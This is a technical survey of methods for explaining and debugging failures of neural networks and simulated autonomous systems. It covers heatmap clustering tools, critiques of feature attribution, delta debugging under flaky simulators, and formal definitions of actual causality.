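A heatmap explains one image, and an engineer with thousands of failing images cannot study them all. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) therefore groups the failing images by their heatmaps. For each layer of the network, its tool, HUDD, computes the distance between the heatmaps of every two failing images and repeatedly merges the closest groups. It then keeps the layer that gives the tightest clusters. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and works out what they have in common.

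The evaluation of HUDD covered six networks, four of which came from a supplier of in-car sensors and detect a driver's gaze, drowsiness, head position and facial landmarks. The gaze network got 5,371 test images wrong, and HUDD sorted them into 16 clusters. Inspecting five images per cluster means looking at 80 images, or 1.5% of those the network got wrong. The clusters suggested different repairs. In some, the gaze angle was close to the border between two classes, which more training images could address. In another, the eye looked straight ahead, and the network had no class for that direction.

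To check whether the clusters match real causes, Fahmy and colleagues listed parameter values likely to confuse each network, such as a gaze angle on a class border. A cluster passed if one of these parameters varied at least 50% less within it than across all failures and had an average close to a listed value. For gaze, 13 of 15 clusters passed, compared with 8 of 14 for drowsiness and 15 of 17 for head position. The second condition is lenient, since half of all possible gaze angles meet it. The borders between gaze classes are 45° apart, and an average counted as close if it was within a quarter of that distance from a border.

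HUDD also selects new images that resemble the clusters, and engineers label these images and add them to the training data. For facial landmarks, this raised accuracy from 45.0% to 75.2%, but labelling the same number of randomly chosen images raised it to 73.8%. Across the six networks, HUDD's advantage over the better of two such baselines was between 0.30 and 2.08 percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from having more data, so the retraining results provide little evidence about whether the clusters capture causes.

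### From clusters to simulator parameters

With HUDD, an engineer has to work out what the images in a cluster share, and she may notice the turned head but miss the angle of the light. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) automates this step with a tool called SEDE, which starts from clusters of real photographs that a network gets wrong. A genetic algorithm then searches for simulator settings that produce varied images whose heatmaps fall inside a cluster. Two further searches produce similar images that make the network fail and close neighbours that it gets right. Because the simulator settings for all these images are known, a rule learner can express the difference between the failing and correctly handled images as ranges of parameters, such as head rotation.

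SEDE was tested on three networks, two for head position and one for facial landmarks. Of 31 clusters, 26 yielded a rule. One of the others may have concerned jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw. For 25 of the 26 rules, the network was significantly less accurate on 500 new images generated under the rule than on random images. For the first head-position network, accuracy was 87.0% on random images and ranged from 6.2% to 79.8% under the rules, so the strongest rule multiplied the failure rate by 7.2 and the weakest by about 1.6.

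Even fresh images don't show that every condition in a rule matters. The learner leaves out any parameter whose range is the same in the failing and the passing images. SEDE adds these parameters back, using their smallest and largest values in the failing images as the range. So a rule may require the head to tilt upwards only because it does in every image from that search.

The retraining results give some evidence that the rules also apply to real photographs. For each network, the researchers generated 50 images per rule, retrained the network on them and measured its accuracy on real images. They did the same with images that HUDD selected and with random simulator images.

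| Network | Original | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| Head position, first simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head position, second simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |

SEDE beats the better alternative by 6 to 10 points, a much larger lead than HUDD had in the earlier study. HUDD even lowered the accuracy of two networks. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that the simulator for those two rarely produces difficult images by chance, so HUDD had few useful ones to select.

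Later work moved away from heatmaps. HUDD needs access to a network's internals, which companies often lack for networks they buy. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) therefore groups failing images by visual similarity. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches on failures with known causes. To create these failures, the researchers took images that a network classified correctly and added one of nine disturbances, such as a face mask, blur or darkness, until the network failed. They then ran 99 combinations of image features and clustering algorithms on six networks and measured purity, the share of a cluster's images that have its most common cause of failure.

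The median purity was 65% for methods that used heatmaps or a compressed form of the image, and 80% for methods that used features from a general-purpose image network without further training. The best combination reached 94.9%. Attaoui and colleagues explain that a heatmap shows which pixels drove the output, but blur and darkness affect every pixel, so two blurred images may have different heatmaps and end up in different clusters. The test put heatmaps at a disadvantage because, for four of the six networks, every added disturbance changed the whole image. However, the general-purpose network contains no information about how the failing network reached its answer. Its features still gave purer clusters, so pure clusters are not evidence that a method has found what the failing network responded to.

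*What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes failure conditions in sentences. It uses a model that represents images and text in the same space to look for sentences that fit the images on which a vision model does badly. This method doesn't require a simulator, but a sentence about poor light is harder to test than a range of lamp angles.

### Using attributions to find new failures

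If attributions carry information about failures, changing the features with high scores should produce failures sooner than changing features at random. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a network that keeps a simulated car in its lane. Each scenario is a road defined by 12 control points, which are moved sideways one at a time until the car leaves the road. The baseline, DeepJanus, picks the point and the direction at random.

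XMutant computes a heatmap for every camera frame. It is more likely to pick a point if the heatmaps change a lot from frame to frame on the stretch of road after it. The researchers tried nine variants, combining three heatmap methods with three ways to choose the direction. The table gives the share of 55 roads on which each approach had produced a failure.

| Steps | Random choice | XMutant, range of nine variants |
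|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 58–87% |
| 20 | 75% | 82–95% |
| 30 | 84% | 87–95% |
| 40 | 95% | 89–95% |

All nine variants were ahead early on, but the lead had disappeared by 40 steps. The scores therefore helped XMutant find failures sooner, without revealing failures that random changes would miss. Computing the heatmaps added only 16% to 19% to the time per step, because the driving simulation takes so long. The experiment is only indirect evidence about what heatmaps highlight, because XMutant chose which point to move by how unstable the heatmaps were. A simpler sign of trouble, such as jerky steering, might have worked as well. Using the heatmaps to choose the direction made no consistent difference. With the best heatmap method, 87% of roads had failed after ten steps when the point moved away from the side with more attention, and 75% when it moved towards that side or in a random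 direction.

Direction mattered much more for handwritten digits. When XMutant moved parts of a digit towards the area with the highest scores, 77% of the images fooled the classifier within 200 steps. When it chose the parts in the same way but moved them in random directions, 24% did, compared with 15% for DeepJanus. Some of this gap may arise because random movements partly cancel out, while movements towards a fixed area add up. A control that kept one random direction throughout would show whether this is the case. In a third task, classifying film reviews, changes guided by LIME also found failures in fewer steps than random changes, but each step took more than 200 times as long.

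### Objections to attribution scores

Different methods often give different scores for the same input. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. The methods often differed on which features were most important, how those features ranked, and whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. In the speed and gap example, a crash at a gap of 5 m and a speed of 20 m/s still happens after a slight change to either, so a method that measures local sensitivity gives both a score of 0. The Shapley value, computed against a baseline with a low speed and a large gap, gives each a score of 1/2.

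Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) reply in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that such methods all approximate the model with a simpler one, but over different neighbourhoods of the input. They recommend choosing the method that best approximates the model over the neighbourhood of interest. This makes many disagreements between methods harmless if the engineer knows whether she is asking about small or large changes to the input, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to know what caused the crash.

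*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a more general limit on methods that are complete, in the sense given above, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the input. If speed is the only feature, completeness makes its score equal to the predicted risk at the actual speed minus the predicted risk at the baseline speed. Two models that agree at both speeds therefore give speed the same score, even if driving slightly faster than the actual speed raises the predicted risk in one and lowers it in the other. For sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, using the scores to infer how a model behaves near the actual input can therefore be no better than guessing.

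This is a worst-case result. It doesn't apply to simple models, such as linear ones, and it doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice. As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and querying the model directly. For example, to learn whether a slightly higher speed raises the risk, an engineer can evaluate the model at several slightly higher speeds.

Huang and Marques-Silva argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that Shapley scores can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the outcome, whatever values the others take. Their examples are small logical functions, but the same problem can arise with obstacles. Suppose a track has obstacles E, F, G and H. The car always crashes when E and F are both present. Otherwise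 it crashes only when G is present with at most one other obstacle, because on a more crowded track it slows down and avoids G. On the full track, E and F guarantee the crash and G is irrelevant, but if the scores are computed by removing obstacles, G gets 1/2 while E and F get 1/3 each.

All four are present in the failing scenario. Keeping E and F guarantees the crash whatever happens to G and H, and removing either E or F prevents it. Yet the Shapley values are 1/3 for E, 1/3 for F, 1/2 for G and −1/6 for H. G has the highest value because it causes crashes on emptier tracks, which the formula includes in its average.

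*On Correcting SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps the Shapley formula but changes what it averages, so that a set of features counts as 1 only if it guarantees the outcome. In the example, E and F then score 1/2 each and G and H score 0. Establishing a guarantee requires checking every possible value of the remaining features, which is rarely feasible for a black box. An engineer who used the original scores to explain this crash would start with the wrong obstacle, though one may defend those scores as an answer to a different question, since G is dangerous on other tracks.

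Some heatmaps also barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains its decisions should change. Heatmaps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, did change. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same picture as before. That picture mostly traces edges in the image, which can look like a convincing explanation.

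Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) show mathematically in *When Explanations Lie* that relevance propagation becomes insensitive to the later layers if it uses only positive weights, because repeated multiplication by non-negative matrices drives all results towards the same pattern. Fahmy and colleagues describe this positive-weight rule for linear layers in HUDD. HUDD may therefore partly group images by which neurons were active, whether or not those neurons affected the answer. The effect should be weaker in layers close to the output, which HUDD can also select.

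Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the sanity check's results depend on the task, since a heatmap may stay the same after randomisation because the object is the only thing in the image worth highlighting. Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the activations below them intact. Neurons with large activations tend to remain influential, so even a faithful heatmap should change only in part. An unchanged heatmap is therefore suspect, but the check can't prove that a heatmap is right or wrong.

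### When the simulator runs every subset

A tester can avoid several of these problems by computing Shapley values from real simulator runs of every subset of obstacles. This requires no surrogate model, which could be wrong, and introduces no error from sampling subsets. The calculation doesn't use the network's weights, so the sanity checks don't apply. The tester can separately remove obstacles that always appeared together in the search, which makes the interventional version an actual experiment. If the test is flaky, v(S) can be the failure rate over repeated runs.

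Choosing a baseline remains a problem for parameters, because simulation can't establish which speed the crash should be compared with. The problem of the two cars with identical scores also remains, since both sets of scores came from complete tables. The problem with obstacle G remains too, although a more precise oracle may help. If the car hits one object when E and F are present and a different one on the emptier tracks, only the first collision is the failure under investigation. Counting only that type of failure gives E and F scores of 1/2 each and G a score of 0. If the car hits the same object in both cases, G keeps its high score.

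However, a tester who has run every subset can look up the answer without scores. The table of runs shows that removing E or F prevents the crash and removing G does not.

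## How is a failing scenario reduced to the parts the failure needs?

A tester who can't run every subset of obstacles can remove parts of the scenario step by step, keeping each removal only if the system still fails. The smaller scenario that remains is quicker to run and easier to read. Delta debugging automates this process. Andreas Zeller and his colleagues developed it for ordinary software, and *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) applies it to a program's input, to changes in its code and to the statements it executes.

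### The algorithm

Delta debugging needs a list of removable parts and a test that can run any selection of them. The test has three possible outcomes: the failure occurs, it doesn't occur, or the result is unresolved, for example because the program can't start with that selection. The failure must occur with the full list and must not occur with the empty list.

The algorithm divides the list into n groups of about equal size, beginning with n = 2. It then applies the first of these rules that fits, and repeats:

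1. If one group fails on its own, keep only that group and return to n = 2.
2. If a group's complement (everything in the list except that group) fails, discard the group and continue with n − 1 groups, but never fewer than two.
3. If there are fewer groups than parts, double n, up to the number of parts.
4. Otherwise, stop.

Early on, a single run can discard half the list. By the time the algorithm stops, every group contains one part, and the algorithm has checked that removing any one part prevents the failure, which makes the result 1-minimal.

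In the four-obstacle example, the car hits the exit barrier when B is present with A, C or both. If the list order is A, B, C, D, the first group is A and B. The car still hits the barrier with only these two, so the algorithm discards C and D. The car finishes when only A or only B is present, so the algorithm stops after three runs and returns A and B. If the order is C, B, A, D, the same steps return C and B.

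The algorithm takes longer when the obstacles are listed in the order A, C, B, D. The car finishes with only A and C, and also with only B and D, so the algorithm splits the list into four single obstacles. None of them causes the crash alone, but the car crashes with C, B and D, so the algorithm removes A. The car also crashes with only C and B, so the algorithm removes D. It again returns C and B, after nine runs.

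Delta debugging thus finds one minimal cause among several, and the order of the list determines which one. It doesn't report that others exist. Cleve and Zeller hold that only a test can prove a cause, because the effect must disappear when the cause does. Obstacle A passes that test in the reduced scenario, where removing it ends the crash. It fails the test on the full track, where C takes its place. (A set such as A and B is a sufficient explanation, which has a formal definition of its own.)

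### How small is the result?

If adding obstacles never prevents a crash, a 1-minimal result contains no smaller selection of obstacles that causes a crash. If it did, that selection would still cause a crash after the tester put back all but one of the missing obstacles, but the algorithm has already tried removing each obstacle on its own and found no crash. A different starting order may still lead to a result with fewer obstacles.

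However, an extra obstacle can prevent a crash, as in the earlier example with obstacles E, F, G and H. The car crashes when E and F are both present, or when G is present with at most one other obstacle. Delta debugging returns E and F if the obstacles are ordered E, F, G, H. If they are ordered E, G, F, H, the first group is E and G. The car crashes with that group and also with G alone, so the algorithm returns G, although removing G from the full track changes nothing. As with the Shapley values, an oracle that separates failure types may prevent this.

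Running the algorithm again on its own output can help. In *Iterating the Minimizing Delta Debugging Algorithm* (2022), repeating it until nothing changed usually gave a smaller result, 67.94% smaller on average when the parts were single characters. Deleting one bracket of a pair often makes text invalid, but a new pass may happen to put both brackets in the same group and can then delete them together. The 67.94% was measured on text, and obstacles on a track probably have fewer such dependencies.

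Delta debugging needs about log₂ n tests at best and n² + 3n at worst for n parts. With 15 obstacles, the worst case is 270 runs, which take a little over two hours at half a minute each. The complete table would take 11 days. Cleve and Zeller's prototype needed far fewer tests than the worst case on their software examples. It reduced 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla browser to three in 39 tests, and an 896-line web page to one line in 57.

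### Invalid scenarios and costly runs

Removing part of a scenario may leave one that the simulator can't run, for example when a pedestrian's starting point depends on the position of a parked van that was removed. Delta debugging treats such a run as unresolved, but many unresolved runs make it slow. Cleve and Zeller had this problem with 8,721 changes to the source code of a debugger, because most combinations of changes did not work together. The algorithm took 470 tests to find the one change responsible. Grouping the changes by the function they belonged to reduced this to 97 tests. A tester can similarly treat the van and the pedestrian as one element.

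Long runs are also hard to reduce, because reproducing a failure near the end of a simulated day means simulating the whole day. *Applying and Extending the Delta Debugging Algorithm for Elevator Dispatching Algorithms* (Valle, Arrieta and Arratibel, 2023) studies this problem at the lift manufacturer Orona. The system under test decides which lift answers each call, and a test input is a list of passengers with their arrival times, floors and destinations. The three failing inputs came from a real building, and each covered 16 hours and more than 3,000 passengers.

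Their version of delta debugging first discards the passengers who arrived after the failure, except those who may have influenced which lift went to the passenger who waited too long. It then looks for a later starting point by keeping the last half of the passengers and running the simulation. If the failure recurs, it halves the list again; otherwise it puts back some of the passengers it removed. This search is simpler than Zeller's, but it only removes passengers from the beginning, so it may keep many irrelevant passengers, and the result need not be 1-minimal.

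The environment-aware variant uses moments when the system is at rest, with every lift stopped, empty and closed. It finds the last such moment before the failure, places the simulated lifts where they stood then, and discards all earlier passengers. If the failure doesn't recur, it tries the previous moment of rest. Once the failure recurs, the halving begins. An expert has to define what counts as rest, and the simulator must be able to start from that state. Restarting this way loses anything else that builds up during the day.

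To keep the failure the same, the researchers also limit how much milder it may become. If the passenger with the longest wait originally waited 300 seconds and the limit is 5%, a reduced input counts as failing only if that passenger still waits at least 285 seconds. The table gives the number of passengers left at this limit and the average time the reduction took. For comparison, the last row gives the results of a method that starts with the affected passenger and adds earlier passengers back one at a time until the failure appears.

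| Procedure | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction, up to the failure | 2,330 | 1,405 | 2,210 |
| Halving | 1,068 (9 min) | 111 (7 min) | 88 (7 min) |
| Restart from rest, then halving | 340 (6 min) | 69 (5 min) | 54 (5 min) |
| Adding back one at a time | 164 (91 min) | 82 (47 min) | 88 (50 min) |

Across all settings, the environment-aware variant was 1.3 to 1.8 times faster than plain halving. For input 1, halving stopped at 1,068 passengers even though the last 164 were enough to cause the failure. Halving misses a shorter failing stretch only if some longer stretch passes, which suggests that adding earlier passengers sometimes prevented the failure. The failure may therefore need fewer passengers than any of these passenger counts.

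Testers can also cut a scenario at both ends. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that does this to find new failures. Foresee searches a run without a crash for moments when another vehicle or a pedestrian came close to the car's predicted path. It clips out a short scenario around each moment, with the other actors at their recorded positions and headings, then makes small changes, such as swapping a vehicle for a faster model. Foresee found 129% more failures than the same procedure with randomly chosen moments.

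Clipping can also produce invalid scenarios. The driving simulator CARLA often rejected the car's recorded position as the end of the new route, so Foresee uses the nearest valid point from the original run. Before using a clip to explain a known crash, a tester would have to check that the clip still ends in the same crash, because restoring locations and directions does not by itself restore speeds or any data the driving software stored in the preceding seconds.

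### Flaky simulators

In many simulators, the same scenario can pass on one run and fail on another, whereas the reduction described so far assumes that each selection of parts always gives the same result. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) ran randomly generated tests ten times each in five setups, with 100 tests for the slowest setup and 1,000 for each of the others. Four setups had four requirements: staying in lane, keeping a distance from other vehicles, keeping a distance from fixed objects and reaching the destination. The fifth checked only lane keeping on an otherwise empty road. The table gives the share of tests that passed in some of the ten runs and failed in others, with the range across requirements.

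| Simulator and driving system | Tests with changing verdicts | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 4–16% | 1.5 min |
| CARLA, Pylot (separate modules) | 0–6% | 5.6 min |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 0–40% | 12 min |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 22–74% | 2 min |
| BeamNG, lane keeping only | 1% | 1 min |

Amini and colleagues call this hard flakiness. Soft flakiness means that a measurement, such as the smallest gap to another car, varies between runs, whether or not the verdict changes. In between 4% and 98% of tests, a measurement varied by more than 5% of the largest variation for that measurement and setup, though the paper's introduction gives the upper figure as 68%. Because the threshold is relative, some of these variations may be tiny in absolute terms.

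The researchers also watched recordings of 40 flaky tests. Only one showed something physically impossible: the streets disappeared beneath the car. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by turning round and round. The rest looked like ordinary driving with slightly different timing, so a car might hit another vehicle in one run and miss it in the next. Discarding the runs with impossible or unstable behaviour would therefore leave most of the flakiness.

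Other estimates of flakiness vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that a third of the CARLA scenarios in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that only 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and discards them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes discarding flaky tests as the usual remedy, but instead combines several simulators and treats results as more reliable when the simulators agree. Neither remedy helps an engineer explain a particular flaky crash.

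Flakiness undermines delta debugging because the algorithm tests each removal with a single run. Suppose a failure recurs in 60% of runs and the scenario contains ten irrelevant obstacles. Removing any of them leaves the rate at 60%, but the algorithm accepts the removal only if its one run fails. If each obstacle gets one run, the probability that the algorithm removes all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so the result will almost certainly include irrelevant obstacles. A later pass may remove some of them, unless the algorithm reuses earlier results to save time.

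Accepting a removal if any of five runs fails would raise that probability to 90%, but it would also make the opposite error more likely. If removing a necessary obstacle lowers the failure rate from 60% to 10%, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five runs fails and the algorithm discards the obstacle. To avoid both errors, the tester needs enough runs to compare failure rates.

### Delta debugging with repeated runs

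*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) compares three algorithms designed for this problem on two systems with different sources of randomness. The first system is another Orona dispatcher. Its randomness comes from the genetic algorithm it uses to assign lifts, while the simulator is deterministic. The tests used six full days of traffic from two buildings, with between 3,105 and 6,558 passengers each. The second system is the Leo Rover, a small robot that a neural network steers around a track using camera images. Its randomness comes from the simulated physics, variation in image-processing time and delays in messages between its components. The rover drove on three circuits modelled on Formula 1 tracks and failed when it left the circuit.

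As in the earlier lift study, the algorithms remove only the beginning of a run. For the lifts, they remove the first passengers of the day. For the rover, they start the simulation further along the track, at a position and heading recorded in the original run.

The same input can make the system fail in several ways, so the researchers first run the original scenario repeatedly and cluster the failures. They target the largest cluster because they assume that the most frequent failure is the most critical. An engineer worried about a rare but dangerous failure would have to choose its cluster herself. The clustering method also matters. K-means, which assigns each failure to the nearest cluster centre, worked for the lifts but split rover failures with a spread of only about 5 cm into three clusters. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes clusters as overlapping bell curves, put them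 all in one cluster.

Stochastic delta debugging, the baseline, runs each candidate 30 times and applies two statistical checks:

- The target failure must not be clearly rarer than in the original. The researchers use Fisher's exact test with a limit of 1.68 on the odds ratio. If the original fails in 18 of 30 runs, for example, this limit requires at least 15 failures from the candidate.
- The failures must resemble the original ones, which means that a Mann–Whitney U test finds no significant difference between them. This is weak evidence of a match when there are few failures to compare.

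Optimised stochastic delta debugging saves time by first running each candidate only once. It provisionally accepts the candidate if the failure belongs to the target cluster and lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the cluster's mean. If the single run doesn't reproduce the failure, the algorithm runs the candidate 30 times and applies the full checks. If the candidate doesn't pass, the algorithm goes back through earlier candidates until one does. It also checks the final result with 30 runs, because a single run could reproduce the failure by chance.

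The environment-aware version also restarts from moments when the system is at rest. Because these moments shift between runs, it uses only periods when the system was at rest in every run that ended in the target failure.

The researchers ran each algorithm ten times on each of the nine scenarios, 270 runs in all. They measured the time the algorithm took, the reduction and the reproduction rate. The reduction is the fraction by which the reduced input shortens the time to failure, so an input that fails in a tenth of the original time has a reduction of 0.9. The reproduction rate is the share of runs of the reduced input that end in the target failure.

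The optimised version had a shorter median time and a larger median reduction than the baseline in all nine scenarios, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The table shows the number of scenarios in which they were significant.

| Measure | Optimised better than baseline | Environment-aware better than optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 2 of 6 lift, 1 of 3 rover | none (slower in 1 lift scenario) |
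| Reduction | 3 of 6 lift, 2 of 3 rover | 1 of 6 lift, 0 of 3 rover |
| Reproduction rate | 1 of 6 lift, 0 of 3 rover | 1 of 6 lift, 0 of 3 rover |

The evidence is fairly convincing that the optimised version takes less time and removes more of the scenario than the baseline, especially when the failure comes late in a long run. Its effect on the reproduction rate is less clear, partly because the baseline's rate was already high. Both algorithms reached 100% in three of the lift scenarios. On the rover, the optimised version had a median of 100% on two circuits and above 80% on the third.

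There is much less evidence for the environment-aware version. Three of its 27 comparisons with the optimised version were significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. In one of those three, a lift scenario, the environment-aware version was slower, by about 43 minutes on average. The paper's text reports a significantly better reproduction rate for it in the sixth lift scenario, but the p-value there is 0.052. The significant result, with a p-value of 0.019, is in the third. Restarting from rest made no significant difference for the rover, which is unsurprising because the rover rarely comes to rest.

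The baseline repeats every candidate 30 times, so the experiment doesn't measure how badly ordinary delta debugging, which runs each candidate once, would have done on these systems.

### Do more reliable failures mean that the cause has been isolated?

The reduced inputs reproduced the target failure more often than the originals in every scenario. Valle, Ali and Arrieta suggest that this is because a long run has more points at which random variation can divert the system before it reaches the failure. For example, if a run contains 40 moments, each with a 1% probability of diverting the rover, the rover reaches the critical bend in 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, of runs. With only ten such moments left at the start, it gets there in 90%. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

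The acceptance rule probably also contributes. It rejects candidates that fail clearly less often than the original but sets no upper limit on the failure rate, so the search is biased toward inputs that fail often. If the reported rates include the runs that led the algorithm to accept an input, chance inflates them further. Measuring the rate on new runs of the final input would remove the effect of chance, but not the bias in the search.

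The paper's abstract goes further and describes the reduced inputs as isolating "the causal conditions of the failure". A high reproduction rate can't establish this for the rover, because the restart keeps the effects of the part it removes. Suppose the rover takes an early bend badly in 60% of runs, drifts to the left, and leaves the track at the next bend because of the drift. Restarting between the bends, from a position recorded in a failing run, places the rover too far to the left every time. The failure rate rises from 60% to 100%, but the reduced input no longer contains the bend where the trouble began, so an engineer would study the wrong bend.

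Restarting the rover at the same point on the track, but in positions recorded in passing runs, would test for this. If it still leaves the track about as often, the earlier driving probably doesn't matter and the reduction removed only irrelevant parts. If it stays on the track, the failure was at least partly caused by whatever put the rover in a different position in the failing run. The test takes about 30 more runs for each restart point and is possible only if some of the original runs passed.

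The lift results are easier to interpret when the algorithm deletes the early passengers without placing the lifts in specific positions. If the failure then occurs more often than before, it didn't need those passengers. This doesn't show whether the failure needs all the remaining passengers, since the algorithms never try to remove one from the middle. Zeller's algorithm could do that, but it would take many simulations because each candidate has to be run repeatedly. For 54 passengers, the smallest number in the table of lift results above, the worst case is 3,078 candidates, or 92,340 simulations at 30 runs each.

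## Which elements are sufficient for the failure, and which are necessary?

Delta debugging returns only one group of elements that is enough to cause the failure, such as obstacles A and B on the four-obstacle track. If an engineer then removes A from the full track, the car will still crash, because B and C are also enough. To prevent the crash, she needs to know every group that can cause it, or to search directly for which obstacles to remove.

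The theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of one past event, such as a particular crash, gives exact definitions for both tasks. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) gave an influential formal definition of actual causality. Other causal research on robots and driving software learns general relations from many runs, so it produces a different kind of explanation.

### Causal graphs learned from many runs

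A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y if changing X would change Y. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, learned such a graph for a robot that stacks one cube on another. They simulated 20,000 attempts and randomly set the upper cube's sideways offsets, the drop height and the colours of both cubes. Because the settings were random, no hidden factor could have influenced both a setting and the outcome. The learned graph has arrows to success from the offsets and the height, but none from the colours.

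To explain a failed attempt, the program divides each offset into five intervals and the height into seven. It then looks for the fewest interval changes that raise the predicted chance of success above 80%. One failed attempt had an offset of 1.5 cm and a drop height of 5 cm. Lowering the drop by one interval raises the prediction from 58% to 91%, so the explanation is that the robot stacked the cube too high. Centring the cube would also have been enough, and the program returns whichever of the two changes it tries first.

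With a 58% success rate, most attempts in that combination of intervals succeed, so the height makes failure more likely but doesn't explain why this attempt failed when most similar ones did not. The model also predicts the success rates of real robots only roughly. In 180 real attempts on each of two robots, predicted and measured success rates agreed by 71% and 69%. For a second task, dropping a ball into a container, the agreement was 72%, and the researchers had to set the direction of four arrows by hand.

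Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, present CART, a tool that learns a graph from whatever tests already exist. Without random settings, it has to deal with common causes. In their example, road type affects both the car's target speed and its distance from the centre of the lane, so speed and distance may be correlated even if speed has no effect. The solution is to compare speeds within each type of road and average over the types:

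P(D | do(V = v)) = Σᵣ P(D | V = v, R = r) · P(R = r)

Here D is the distance from the lane centre, V is the target speed, R is the road type, and do(V = v) means that the tester sets the speed instead of observing it. The formula is correct only if the graph includes every common cause, which we can't confirm from the data. In a simulated test, road type and target speed are both settings, so the arrow between them presumably reflects how someone chose the tests, not how the car works.

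Giamattei and colleagues tested CART on the driving system Pylot with 16 scenario settings. After learning from 50 tests, CART predicted how close another 50 came to a safety violation, with an error of 5% to 6%. The surrogate models of a rival tool, SAMOTA, had an error of 15%, although they ranked the tests slightly better. Starting from 100 earlier tests, CART found an average of 13.65 violations in two hours, compared with 8.80 for SAMOTA. CART's graph linked collisions with other vehicles mainly to target speed, weather and the presence of a vehicle ahead. An engineer can treat these as possible causes, but the graph doesn't show which of them mattered in a given crash.

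Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems based on Causal Bayesian Networks*, built their causal graph from more than 300,000 accident records from Maryland. Accident records don't include journeys without accidents, so they can show which conditions occur together in accidents, but not which ones make an accident more likely.

### Where the but-for test fails

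The simplest test for the cause of a single event, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the event would have happened without it. In the four-obstacle example, only B passes, because A and C can each take the other's place. This is overdetermination, which Elimelech and colleagues illustrate with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest when one match would have been enough. Neither is a but-for cause of the fire, but it would be strange to say that neither caused it.

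*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a related difficulty called preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Again, neither throw passes the but-for test, although most people would say that Suzy's throw, not Billy's, broke the bottle.

Halpern's definition allows several facts to be a cause together. A set of facts is a cause if changing all of them would have prevented the event and changing only some of them would not have. When checking this, we can hold other facts as they actually were. For the arsonists, the cause is both matches together, and each match is part of a cause. For the bottle, we can hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit it. The bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause.

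Other definitions give different answers in some cases. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) sets out twelve formal definitions of actual causation, one of them equivalent to Halpern's. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is right, and that one can only show that a definition is useful. His three versions all count any single fact that passes the but-for test as a cause, so the dispute is mainly about cases like A and C.

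### Sufficient sets, necessary sets and responsibility

Let N be the set of all obstacles in the failing scenario. For each subset S of N, let F(S) be 1 if the car has the same type of failure as in the original scenario when only the obstacles in S are on the track, and 0 otherwise.

- S is a sufficient explanation if F(S) = 1 and F(S′) = 0 for every smaller set S′ contained in S.
- R is a necessary explanation if F(N∖R) = 0 and F(N∖R′) = 1 for every smaller set R′ contained in R.

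A search for a sufficient explanation adds obstacles back to an empty track, while a search for a necessary one removes obstacles from the full track. Necessary explanations are also actual causes in Halpern's sense, because the only other facts to hold fixed are the remaining obstacles, which the search already leaves in place.

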